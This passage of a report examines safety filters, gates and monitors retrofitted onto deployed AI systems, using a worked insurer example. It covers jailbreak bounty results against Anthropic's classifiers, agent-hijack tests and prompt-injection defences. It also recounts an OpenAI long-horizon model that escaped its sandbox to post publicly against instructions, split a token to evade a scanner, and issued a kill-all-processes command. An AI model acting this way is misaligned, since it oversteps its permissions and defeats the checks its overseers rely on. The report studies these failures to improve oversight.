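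The service has to choose a point on the frontier by weighing the harm of a miss against the harm of a wrongful block. A medium rating covers 150 violating requests a day and 3,996 permitted ones, so blocking them all makes sense only if a miss does more than about 27 times as much harm as a wrongful block. That may well be true when the miss is a false promise to pay €7,400 and the wrongful block only delays a letter by an hour.

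Ray also tested 23 models as judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of which were violating. One of them, Google's Gemma-2-9B, had to block 78 per cent of permitted instructions to meet a target of missing no more than 10 per cent of violating ones. When Ray lowered the target to 5 per cent, the calibration method made every judge block everything. This mostly reflects the small sample, because each calibration used only half of the violating instructions, 17 or 18, and Ray's method needs at least 19 to certify a 5 per cent miss rate, even for a perfect filter.

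### What a system does after a block

Theorem 2 assumes that the filter's decisions don't affect the requests it receives later. In practice, a customer whose message is blocked may reword it, and an agent may try another tool.

Ray's Proposition 2 compares two assistants that behave identically when no filter is running. The filter judges both equally well, but after a block one assistant gives up and the other proposes a new violation. Recordings made without the filter look the same for both, so no analysis of them can show which assistant is safer with the filter on. If the second assistant tries ten different wordings and the filter has an independent 5 per cent chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent.

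To measure this effect, Ray ran an agent with and without gates through 949 simulated tasks in which an attacker tried to hijack it:

| | Successful attacks | Calls the gate blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 45 (4.7%) | None | 25.4% |
| Gate with a smaller judge model | 4 (0.4%) | 78% | 18.0% |
| Gate with a larger judge model | 30 (3.2%) | 12% | 24.3% |

The gate with the smaller judge stopped most attacks, but largely because it blocked most of what the agent tried to do. The other gate interfered much less, and its effect on attacks could have been due to chance.

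In a separate set of 389 tasks, Ray compared each task's outcome with and without a gate. With the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. With the larger judge, the figures were 29 and 22. Unless the agent's choices vary between identical runs, the gates caused some attacks to succeed.

The insurer should therefore treat a trial on last year's conversations as a first check. The insurer can use it to count how many letters a new filter would have held, but not to learn what the assistant or the customers would have done next. To learn that, the insurer has to switch the filter on, perhaps for a small random share of conversations at first.

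### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for its own filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an input filter and an output filter that stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers wrote rules about what to permit and forbid, had a language model generate examples of both, and trained the filters on those examples. The output filter rechecks the reply with every token, so it can cut the reply off partway.

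Anthropic invited 405 people to try to get past a prototype filter, offering up to $15,000 for a method that worked on ten forbidden questions. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours. None of the 113 reports they submitted described a method that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. But the prototype refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical for ordinary use.

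A later version, aimed at chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals. In automated tests, Claude blocked 95 per cent of attempts with these filters and 14 per cent without them. This version was far more practical, but the 183 people had attacked a different one.

Sharma and colleagues traced one participant's apparent success against the prototype to a software error, which let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the filter flagged the reply. The insurer could make the same kind of mistake when connecting a filter it has bought, so it should test the whole path to the customer.

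*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on the successor, again with Anthropic's own figures. Its filters judge each reply together with the request that led to it. The final version checks every exchange using little computing power and sends about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to a second, more accurate classifier. In the table, a serious breach is a method that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

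| System | Attempts | Serious breaches | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Request and reply judged together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

These results are impressive, but the improvement is smaller than it first looks. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent reported in 2025. But in their own comparison, the previous generation's rate was only 0.073 per cent, and two of the newer versions had lower rates than the final one. The breach counts are also small. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 breaches on average, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time.

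The final refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment, in which the filters ran on live traffic for a month and recorded what they would have blocked without blocking it. This is a good way to estimate how often the filters would block ordinary users, but by Ray's argument it cannot show what those users would do after a refusal.

The insurer could copy part of this design by giving its output filter the customer's message as well as the draft reply. It cannot copy the first stage of the final version, which reads the model's internal activations, because only a company that runs the model has access to them. The insurer's task may also be harder, because a false promise of payment uses the same words as a true one, whereas weapons chemistry has a distinctive vocabulary.

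### Comparing products

Results are much more uneven for filters that companies can buy or download. *TRACE* (2026) measured the miss rates and false-block rates of 18 guardrail models, which are models trained to act as filters. It tested them on users' prompts, on the intermediate reasoning that some models write before they answer, and on final replies. The balance between the two kinds of error varied widely. Google's ShieldGemma models and Meta's Llama Guard 2 wrongly blocked safe content much more often than they missed unsafe content. Determined users have defeated many filters, so a good result on a fixed set of test prompts doesn't show that a filter will stop people who keep trying.

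Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products for AI systems, found that output filters rarely blocked harmless replies. It attributed this largely to the models behind the filters, which seldom wrote anything that needed blocking. When a malicious prompt got past the input filter and the model wrote something harmful, the output filter sometimes missed it. An output filter's good results may therefore mostly reflect how rarely the model writes harmful replies, and they may not hold if the model changes.

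The choice of measure can also hide a product's weaknesses. The consultancy Wavestone selected nine products for its *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, ran them with their default settings and compared them by F1 score, which combines the share of violations that a filter catches with the share of its blocks that are correct. *Poly-Guard* (2025) covers 19 filters, including Microsoft's and Amazon's commercial services, and reports the false-block rate and the share of violations caught alongside the F1 score.

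An F1 score depends heavily on how common violations are in the test. The filter that misses 5 per cent of violating requests and blocks 0.5 per cent of permitted ones has an F1 score of 0.97 out of 1 on a test with 1,000 of each. On the service's real traffic, where only 1 request in 1,000 violates the rules, it scores 0.27. A buyer should ask for the miss rate and the false-block rate separately and work out the result for its own traffic.

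### Written rules for agents

An agent's actions are easier to filter because they usually have a fixed form, such as a payment with an amount and a recipient. Several research systems use this fixed form to enforce written rules of the kind that Theorem 1 covers.

In AgentSpec, which Wang, Poskitt and Sun developed, each rule has a trigger, conditions to check and a response. The insurer's rule might trigger whenever the assistant tries to use the payment tool. If the amount is above €5,000 and there is no approval, the response is to ask a handler. In the developers' own tests, AgentSpec prevented more than 90 per cent of unsafe actions by agents that run code, and every hazardous action by simulated household robots.

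Those results depend on someone writing the right rules. When the developers had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules for the household robots, the rules caught only about 71 per cent of the dangerous cases. Enforcement was as exact as before, but the rules did not cover all the dangerous cases.

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and elsewhere published in 2025, protects agents against instructions hidden in documents. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted documents but cannot use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a policy before each action. If the garage's email contains a new bank account number, for example, the software records that the number came from an email, and a policy can forbid payments to that account.

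CaMeL's developers report that it completed 77 per cent of tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks, with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system. The loss is modest for a guarantee that doesn't depend on recognising an attack. But CaMeL doesn't stop a model from misreading an estimate or writing a misleading letter.

Neither system changes the model's weights, but CaMeL takes more work to adopt. The insurer could add AgentSpec rules wherever its software already calls a tool. To use CaMeL, it would have to rebuild most of the software around the model. A company that wrote its own assistant could do that, but a deployer that bought a finished one probably couldn't.

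### Grok's image tool

In late December 2025, users of the social network X were asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that the group found people in "minimal attire" in 53 per cent of the images. Of those people, 81 per cent appeared to be women and 2 per cent appeared to be 18 or younger, as judged by another AI model.

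xAI's first response was to limit who could use the tool. On 9 January 2026 it restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, who, as Fortune (2026) notes, are at least easier to identify if they misuse it. The standalone Grok app still let people make images without paying, as Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported the same day. The restriction did nothing about what a subscriber could ask for.

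Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. It is examining, among other things, whether X took appropriate steps to keep people in the UK from seeing illegal content, reassessed the risks before changing its service, and used effective age checks for pornography. Mann (2026) reports in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* that Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases can ask a court to have the service blocked.

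X announced stronger measures two days later. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) links them to the worldwide backlash. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI Moves to Rein in Grok After Backlash Over Explicit Images* quotes the company as saying technological measures would stop the Grok account from editing images of real people "in revealing clothing, such as bikinis". The limits also applied to paying subscribers. The company said it would also block some image generation by location.

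None of these measures required changing the image model's weights, and the announcement quoted there doesn't mention such a change. xAI may also have retrained the model, but outsiders cannot tell.

The restrictions soon proved incomplete. In the UK, some requests produced a refusal message, but The Verge found that people there could still undress images of real women through X's apps and websites, even with free accounts, according to TechSpot. Nine Reuters journalists then tested Grok for *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), published on 3 February. Grok still produced sexualised images in some cases, even when they told it that the people shown had not consented. Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026) reports that the test used "dozens" of prompts.

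Reuters describes the January measures as curbs on Grok's public output, and X's statement refers to the Grok account. The failures may therefore have happened because X protected only some of the routes to the image model. A filter on the payment tool would be just as incomplete if the assistant could also pay customers through a refund tool.

These tests show that the safeguards failed, but not how often. AI Forensics counted images that ordinary users requested before the restrictions, while the Reuters journalists wrote their own prompts afterwards, so the two results don't give a before-and-after comparison. Repeating the AI Forensics count on posts from February would have given a better comparison, though it would have missed images people made in private.

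Ofcom's October 2026 update also covers X's first quarterly report on how it handles suspected hate and terror content (Ofcom, 2026). By then, the Grok investigation had moved to its decision phase and had found failures in age checks, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). That finding is little evidence of how well the image filter works, because a site can check every visitor's age perfectly and still let adults make illegal images.

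### ChatGPT's safety router

OpenAI used a router for a different kind of danger. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT. On 2 September, OpenAI said it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to one of its reasoning models, even if the user had chosen a different model. Reasoning models spend longer working through a problem before they answer.

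Users began to notice the switches in late September. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, explained that the router worked message by message and that each switch was temporary. ChatGPT would say which model was active if a user asked. Some people who had chosen an older model, GPT-4o, objected that OpenAI was overriding their choice. In early October, OpenAI made the router switch to an updated GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, instead.

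The router didn't require any change to GPT-4o, which still answered the messages the router didn't send elsewhere. But OpenAI was retraining GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress, so the models that received the sensitive messages did change.

OpenAI reported on 27 October that, in a test on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 91 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for the previous GPT-5. This is OpenAI's own measurement, and it covers the model that receives the routed messages, not the router. OpenAI gave no figures for how many people in distress the router missed or how many messages it switched unnecessarily.

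The company estimated that about 0.05 per cent of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose the router caught 95 per cent of those and wrongly switched 0.5 per cent of the rest. Out of every million messages, it would correctly switch 475 and wrongly switch about 5,000, so more than nine in ten switches would be mistakes.

Such a router could still be worth having. A person whose message is wrongly switched still gets an answer, usually a good one, so OpenAI can accept far more wrongly switched messages than it could wrongly blocked ones. The missed messages matter more and are harder to count. OpenAI would need clinicians to read a random sample of the messages that the router did not switch. If 0.05 per cent of messages come from people at risk, a sample of 10,000 would contain only about five such messages even if the router caught nothing.

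## Monitoring a system that cannot be changed

A monitor cannot prevent a violation the way the payment gate does, but it is useful for detecting problems nobody foresaw and for checking rules that would block too many harmless replies if a filter enforced them.

Suppose the claims assistant starts telling customers that they have 30 days to report flood damage, when their policies give them 90. No filter catches the mistake because nobody expected it. Dealing with it takes five steps: record, detect, escalate, act and verify. The insurer's software records each reply, along with the versions of the model and instructions that produced it. A program or an employee detects the wrong deadline and escalates the problem to someone who can deal with it. That person acts, perhaps by sending all flood questions to claims handlers. Then somebody verifies that customers are no longer being given the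 wrong deadline and that the insurer has corrected it with everyone who was.

Even a complete log protects no one unless somebody reads it. Verification is probably the easiest step to skip, because the problem looks solved once someone has switched something off. If the assistant answers both chats and emails and the manager switches off only the chats, customers will keep receiving the wrong deadline by email.

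### Authority and time to act

Suppose the assistant gives two customers an hour the wrong deadline. If the insurer takes six hours to detect the problem and two more to shut down the flood answers, 16 customers receive the wrong deadline (2 × (6 + 2)). Halving the detection time would reduce that to 10, while halving the shutdown time would reduce it only to 14.

Those figures assume that someone is there to respond. If the alert arrives at seven in the evening and the first person allowed to switch off the assistant starts work at nine the next morning, the shutdown takes at least 14 hours and at least 40 customers get the wrong deadline. A better detector would do little to shorten this delay. The insurer needs someone on the night shift with access to the switch and permission to use it. That permission needs to cover alerts that may be false, because an employee who expects to be blamed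 for every unnecessary shutdown will wait for a manager.

Staff also need time to read the alerts. If the assistant handles 50,000 conversations a day and the detector wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of them, staff will have about 250 false alarms to check each day. At five minutes each, that takes about 21 hours, or most of the working day for three people. With fewer people, the queue grows and staff find real violations later.

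For some harms, no response is fast enough. Once a payment has left the bank, an alert can help only with the next one.

### What an operator can watch from outside

The insurer can record inputs and outputs at the control points it already has, although keeping them puts customers' privacy at risk. Simple statistics are often useful, such as the average length of a reply, the share of replies the filter blocks and the share of customers who ask for a person. If all three rise sharply on the same afternoon, the supplier may have changed the model without telling anyone.

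Sequences of actions can reveal problems that single actions don't. Suppose the assistant changes a customer's bank details, pays €4,900 and then changes the details back. Each step is within the assistant's permissions, and the payment is below the €5,000 limit. A monitor that checks the three steps together could raise an alert.

The people using the system can change even when the system does not. Before a storm, 70 per cent of the assistant's conversations might concern cars, 25 per cent homes and 5 per cent travel. Afterwards, the shares are 45, 50 and 5 per cent. Credit-scoring teams often measure such a shift with the population stability index. For each category, they subtract the old share from the new one, multiply the result by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old, and add up the results:

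(0.45 − 0.70) × ln(0.45/0.70) + (0.50 − 0.25) × ln(0.50/0.25) + 0 ≈ 0.11 + 0.17 = 0.28

A common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.25 as a large shift. A shift that large means the insurer should repeat its last test, which mostly covered car claims. It doesn't necessarily mean that the assistant is giving worse answers.

Complaints can reveal problems the insurer never thought to look for, but they arrive late and many people never complain. A customer who learns on day 40 that the deadline was day 30 may give up on the claim. The insurer should therefore also track outcomes, including claims customers abandon, decisions handlers reverse on appeal and payments it has to recover.

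The supplier that runs the model can see more than the insurer. It can read the model's full reasoning text and measure its internal activations, the numbers the model computes along the way. The insurer gets only what the supplier chooses to share, which may be a summary of the reasoning or nothing. The supplier can also compare traffic from many customers, so it might notice an attacker who tries the same trick once on each of ten insurers. Access to reasoning text is not a permanent solution, since OpenAI reported in September 2026 that a newer model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

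### How long a random sample takes

Reading every conversation is too expensive, so suppose the insurer has staff read a random 1 per cent, or 500 of its 50,000 a day. If 1 conversation in 10,000 breaks a rule, the chance that a conversation breaks the rule and is sampled is 1/10,000 × 1/100, or one in a million. On average, the insurer will handle a million conversations over 20 days before staff read one that breaks the rule.

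By then staff will have read about 10,000 conversations, and about 100 violations will have occurred. Staff have an even chance of sampling a violation within 14 days, but about a 5 per cent chance of sampling none in 60. A month of clean samples is therefore poor evidence that nothing is wrong.

Choosing which conversations to read helps far more than reading a little faster. Suppose a cheap program scores every conversation for risk, and half of all violations fall in the riskiest 1 per cent. If staff read those 500 conversations instead, they should find their first violation after the system has handled about 20,000 conversations, which takes less than half a day, for the same amount of work. But they would learn nothing about the other half of the violations, so the insurer still needs a smaller random sample to find violations outside the riskiest 1 per cent.

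### OpenAI's long-running model

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI gave a limited number of its staff access to a model trained to work on one task for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the model also did things that the company had not anticipated in its tests before release.

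In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the model followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox (the closed environment meant to keep it off the outside network), found one and posted the result on GitHub.

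OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it. The leak did little harm because the leaked idea was a training technique. If the model had posted a customer's medical file, closing the page would not have made it private again. The useful time to intervene was the hour before the leak. Earlier models had given up when they met the same obstacle, so a long search for a way around it was a warning sign.

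In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. A scanner recognised an authentication token, a string of characters that works like a password, and blocked the first attempt. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never checked the whole string. OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable on its own. The model openly described what it was doing in both its reasoning and its comments to the user, so a monitor could have detected this case from the comments alone.

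OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that checks the model's whole sequence of actions for signs that it is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause a session, which makes it partly a filter, and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. The user knows the task and has the authority to stop it, but may not be the most sceptical judge if they badly want the result.

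To test the new safeguards, OpenAI reran a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones. It gives no miss rate or false-alarm rate, and it notes that the model did not necessarily repeat its earlier misbehaviour in the reruns. The low severity was also partly due to luck. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on the machine it was using, and it did no damage only because it timed out.

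OpenAI then restored limited access. When it published its account several weeks later, on 20 July, it had observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards and was still adjusting the monitor to interrupt people less often.

OpenAI added the monitor and the new tools for inspecting a session without changing the model, but it also trained the model further, partly to make it better at remembering instructions during long tasks. The quiet weeks could be due to the training, the monitor or both. A company that only rents such a model could add a monitor for the model's actions, but it could not repeat the training.

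### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it constantly and take over when necessary. The person who must act is therefore already in the car, and the software has to check that they are paying attention.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, concluded that the software did this job badly. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) reviews 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 and sets aside 489, for example because data were missing or another driver was at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 111, the car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering, and in 145 it left a wet or otherwise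 slippery road. The agency found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver appeared to play a role.

On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled every Autopilot-equipped car in the United States, about two million. The remedy was an over-the-air software update, so owners did not have to visit a garage. According to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024), Tesla said in its defect notice that it disagreed with NHTSA's findings. In the same notice, Tesla conceded that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

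NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes:

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Drivers overlook warnings | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring just after they switch it on |
| Drivers use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls |
| Drivers repeatedly ignore warnings | A one-week suspension from Autopilot after three or five forced shut-offs |
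| Drivers think Autopilot is still steering when it isn't | An optional setting that makes an accidental steering override switch off cruise control too, so the car slows noticeably |

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that about 90 per cent of the cars had the update by the first quarterly count in 2024 and almost 99 per cent by the end of 2025. But installation counts don't measure whether drivers pay more attention.

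On 25 April 2024, the day it closed the original investigation, NHTSA began checking whether the update worked. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (NHTSA, 2024) cites 20 crashes of cars that already had the update. They fell into the same three groups as before: nine frontal collisions, six losses of grip and five accidental overrides. In preliminary tests with the cabin camera covered, the agency found no difference between the timing of the first warnings before and after the update. The setting meant to prevent confusion about steering was off by default in recalled cars, and drivers could change it while driving.

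Some crashes would happen even with a good remedy, so twenty crashes do not prove that this one failed. The agency needs crashes per mile to judge it, and therefore asked Tesla for weekly mileage with Autopilot in use, separately for cars with and without the update. It also asked how many warnings and suspensions drivers had received, and how many cars had the optional setting switched on. An insurer that adds a monitor should collect the same kind of figures from the first day, since they may be impossible to reconstruct later.

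The latest known step in the review came in August 2024, when NHTSA (2024) gave Tesla until 4 September to submit attachments to one of its answers. It is unclear whether the agency has reached a conclusion since. In April 2026 it closed a separate investigation into a feature that moves parked Teslas by smartphone, after Tesla had issued software fixes. According to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*, the agency stressed that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed.

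The five changes come close to a true retrofit. They alter warnings, thresholds, settings and access, and none of them obviously requires retraining the software that recognises the road. But Tesla also released separate updates to reduce crashes on slippery roads and in high-speed turn lanes, which may have changed how the cars drive. If crashes fell, it would be hard to tell how much the recall had contributed. Only Tesla could install any of these updates. A taxi company using Teslas could have trained its drivers or told them not to use Autopilot, but it could not have changed when the warnings began.

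### The EU's monitoring duty and older systems

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to set up a post-market monitoring system in proportion to the risks. Providers must use it to collect and analyse performance data throughout the AI system's life, to check whether the AI system still meets the Act's requirements. Much of the data has to come from deployers, who must monitor the AI system according to its instructions. A deployer with reason to believe that the AI system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

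The provider has to write a monitoring plan and keep it with the system's technical documentation. The European Union's Digital Omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose a single template, so that providers can fit the plan to their own organisation. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. That is three months before the first high-risk rules apply, which leaves little time for a provider that has to design its logs around the plan.

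Article 73 also requires providers to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. They must generally report within 15 days of learning of the incident, within 10 if someone has died, and within two for the most widespread cases and for disruption of critical infrastructure. These deadlines suit an authority that wants to investigate, but they are much too slow for stopping a fault, since one that causes two violations an hour would cause 720 in 15 days.

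Reports usually go to the national authority in the country where the incident happened. Under the Omnibus, they go instead to the Commission's AI Office for many systems developed by the same company or corporate group as the underlying model. The insurer's model comes from an outside company, so the insurer would ordinarily report any serious incident with its pricing tool to a national authority.

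Neither duty applies to the pricing tool while it stays exempt, because the exemption covers the whole Act except its bans. Similar tools intended for public authorities must meet both duties by August 2030. Other laws may fill some of the gap. For example, medical-device law requires manufacturers to report serious incidents with their devices, whether or not the AI Act applies.

Monitoring is probably the hardest requirement to justify exempting, because adding a monitor doesn't require redesigning the system. It would also be unlikely to end the tool's exemption, since every customer would get the same quote as before. Without monitoring, nobody gathers the evidence that would show whether an exempt system is harming people. A regulator would need the same evidence to apply a test like the NRC's to old AI systems.

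## What a retrofit must not break

The claims assistant was answering most customers correctly before anyone added a filter to it. A retrofit is compatible with a system if it adds protection without breaking what already works. To test this, the insurer can split it into separate conditions:

| Condition | A test for the claims assistant |
|---|---|
| It fits the existing interface | Every program that receives the assistant's output can also cope with a reply or payment that the wrapper has held |
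| It keeps to limits on delay and cost | At least 99 in 100 replies arrive no more than half a second later than before, at an extra cost of no more than one cent each |
| It preserves correct work | Of every 1,000 replayed requests, no more than five go from right to wrong |
| It leaves other safeguards working | The insurer reruns every attack that the system stopped before, and the system still stops them all |
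| It respects limits on logging | Each stored record has a purpose, a deletion date and a list of people who may read it |
| It fails in a known way | When staff switch the wrapper off without warning, the assistant does what the written plan says |
| The insurer can remove it | After removal, the assistant performs as it did before installation |

The insurer can choose its own limits, but it should choose them before testing, or it may be tempted to pick numbers the wrapper has already met. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan et al., 2026) describes a similar check for new versions of robot skills. The check covers whether the rest of the software can still use the skill, whether existing policies still constrain it, whether it behaves acceptably, and whether the robot can still stop safely and return to the old version.

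A wrapper can make every decision correctly and still fail some of these tests. Suppose the insurer's payment software resends an instruction if it gets no answer within 30 seconds, and a new gate takes 40 seconds on a busy day. The bank may then receive the same payment twice.

One safeguard can also disable another. If a privacy filter replaces account numbers with a new random code each time, the gate that adds up each recipient's payments will treat every payment as the first, and the €6,000 cap will never apply. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) uses the term "robustness negative flip" for the equivalent loss of protection in an updated model.

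Limits on logging make a retrofit harder to test, because a realistic replay needs real conversations, some of which contain medical details. If the insurer buys its filter from another company, that company may also see the conversations, which the insurer's contracts or data protection law may forbid. A small sample with the names removed is safer to keep, but it can't be used to test a filter meant to recognise names.

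### Counting what broke

Suppose the insurer replays 10,000 old requests with and without a new filter. The assistant handles 9,200 correctly without it and 9,170 with it, so accuracy falls by only 0.3 percentage points. Comparing the results request by request gives a fuller picture:

| | Right with the filter | Wrong with the filter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 9,150 | 50 | 9,200 |
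| Wrong without it | 20 | 780 | 800 |
| Total | 9,170 | 830 | 10,000 |

The filter corrected 20 requests and broke 50. Each of the 50 is a negative flip, a case that the system handled correctly before a retrofit and wrongly after it. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defines the negative flip rate as the number of negative flips divided by the number of all cases, here 50/10,000, or 0.5 per cent.

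*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) had earlier proposed measuring the share of a system's correct answers that stay correct after a change. For the assistant, that share is 9,150 of 9,200, or about 99.5 per cent. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (2020) calls this score backward trust compatibility. The paper also measures the share of remaining errors that are old. Of the assistant's 830 errors, 780 are old, and the other 50, about 6 per cent, are mistakes that claims handlers have not learned to look for.

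Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, instead divide the negative flips by the number of answers the old model got right, which gives 50/9,200, or 0.54 per cent. The difference is small for a system that is usually right, but for one that is right half the time, their rate is twice Yan's. A regulator that limits the negative flip rate therefore has to specify the denominator.

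New mistakes can do more harm than old ones because people learn where a system is reliable. Bansal and colleagues imagine a doctor who has learned to trust a system's predictions about elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a system that is right 98 per cent of the time instead of 95, but makes mistakes about elderly patients. Bansal and colleagues also ran an experiment in which online workers played 150 rounds of a game with an AI adviser. For some workers, the adviser's accuracy rose from 80 to 85 per cent halfway through. Those whose improved adviser made new kinds of mistakes did worse than workers whose adviser had not changed.

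Replacing a model can introduce many new errors even if accuracy stays the same. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers with the same design and accuracy (78.3 per cent) that differed only in the random starting point of their training. Swapping one for the other would introduce new errors in about 5.2 per cent of cases.

A filter that only blocks can do less damage, because it can break a correct answer only by withholding it. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, tested such a filter on a small model that answers multiple-choice questions about images. When a score suggests that a question has no valid answer, the filter replaces the model's answer with "none of the above". At its default cut-off, the filter raised the share of unanswerable questions that the model correctly declined from 55 to 92 per cent, but it also replaced correct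 answers to 298 of the 5,626 answerable questions.

Zhang then used separate data to choose the cut-off, based on a limit on how many correct answers the filter could lose. With a limit of 0.5 per cent, the model declined 74 per cent of the unanswerable questions and lost 8 correct answers. With a limit of zero, it declined 62 per cent and lost none. A rival method that changed the model's parameters lowered accuracy on answerable questions by only 0.37 percentage points, but that was the net result of losing 62 correct answers and correcting 41 wrong ones.

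Zhang's filter reads the model's scores for its first token, which the insurer's supplier may not share. But the insurer could use the same method to choose the cut-off for any filter that produces a score.

Counting flips is harder when a model's answers vary from run to run. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two versions of Meta's Llama model the same 2,000 exam questions ten times each. Comparing one answer per version missed 42 per cent of the questions on which performance had reliably changed, and a quarter of the changes it found were noise. Cacioli estimates that three runs per question are enough for fairly reliable scores.

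### How small costs add up

The insurer might add three filters over three years, each of which wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of good replies. If their mistakes are independent, a good reply gets past all three with probability 0.995³ ≈ 0.985, so together they wrongly block about 1.5 per cent. A fourth filter with the same error rate would keep the total just within the 2 per cent that the model clause allows, but a fifth would raise it to about 2.5 per cent. The total is lower if the filters tend to block the same good replies, so the insurer has to test them together to measure it.

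The problem is worse for agents because one task takes many steps. If a gate wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of actions, it will block at least one step in about 10 per cent of 20-step tasks. With three such gates, the figure rises to about 26 per cent.

Delays also add up. If the input filter takes 80 milliseconds, a filter for attached documents 120, the payment gate 50 and the output filter 250, running them one after another takes 500 milliseconds. The insurer can reduce the total by running some checks at the same time.

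| Arrangement | Added delay |
|---|---|
| All four in sequence | 80 + 120 + 50 + 250 = 500 ms |
| Input and document filters in parallel | 120 + 50 + 250 = 420 ms |
| Input and document filters while the model writes | 50 + 250 = 300 ms |

The gate has to run before the output filter, which uses the gate's decision. In the last arrangement, the insurer discards the reply if either early filter blocks the request, so it pays for some replies that nobody reads. It also has to keep the model from using tools until both early filters have finished.

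An average can hide slow cases. If each of the four checks takes more than a second on 1 per cent of requests, and these slow cases are independent, about 4 per cent of requests will have at least one slow check. Each check on its own would meet the insurer's limit of 1 per cent, but the four together would not, and running two of them in parallel wouldn't change that.

A check that uses less compute can handle most of the traffic, as in Anthropic's two-stage classifiers. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, describes a similar division between a small filter and a larger one. If the larger filter takes 400 milliseconds and reviews 5 per cent of requests, it adds an average of 20 milliseconds per request, but customers whose requests it reviews wait the full 400.

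### Filters that work worse in some languages

Suppose 9,500 of the insurer's 10,000 replayed requests were in German and 500 in Turkish, and 31 of the 50 broken requests were in Turkish. The negative flip rate is still 0.5 per cent overall, but it is 0.2 per cent for German speakers and 6.2 per cent for Turkish speakers.

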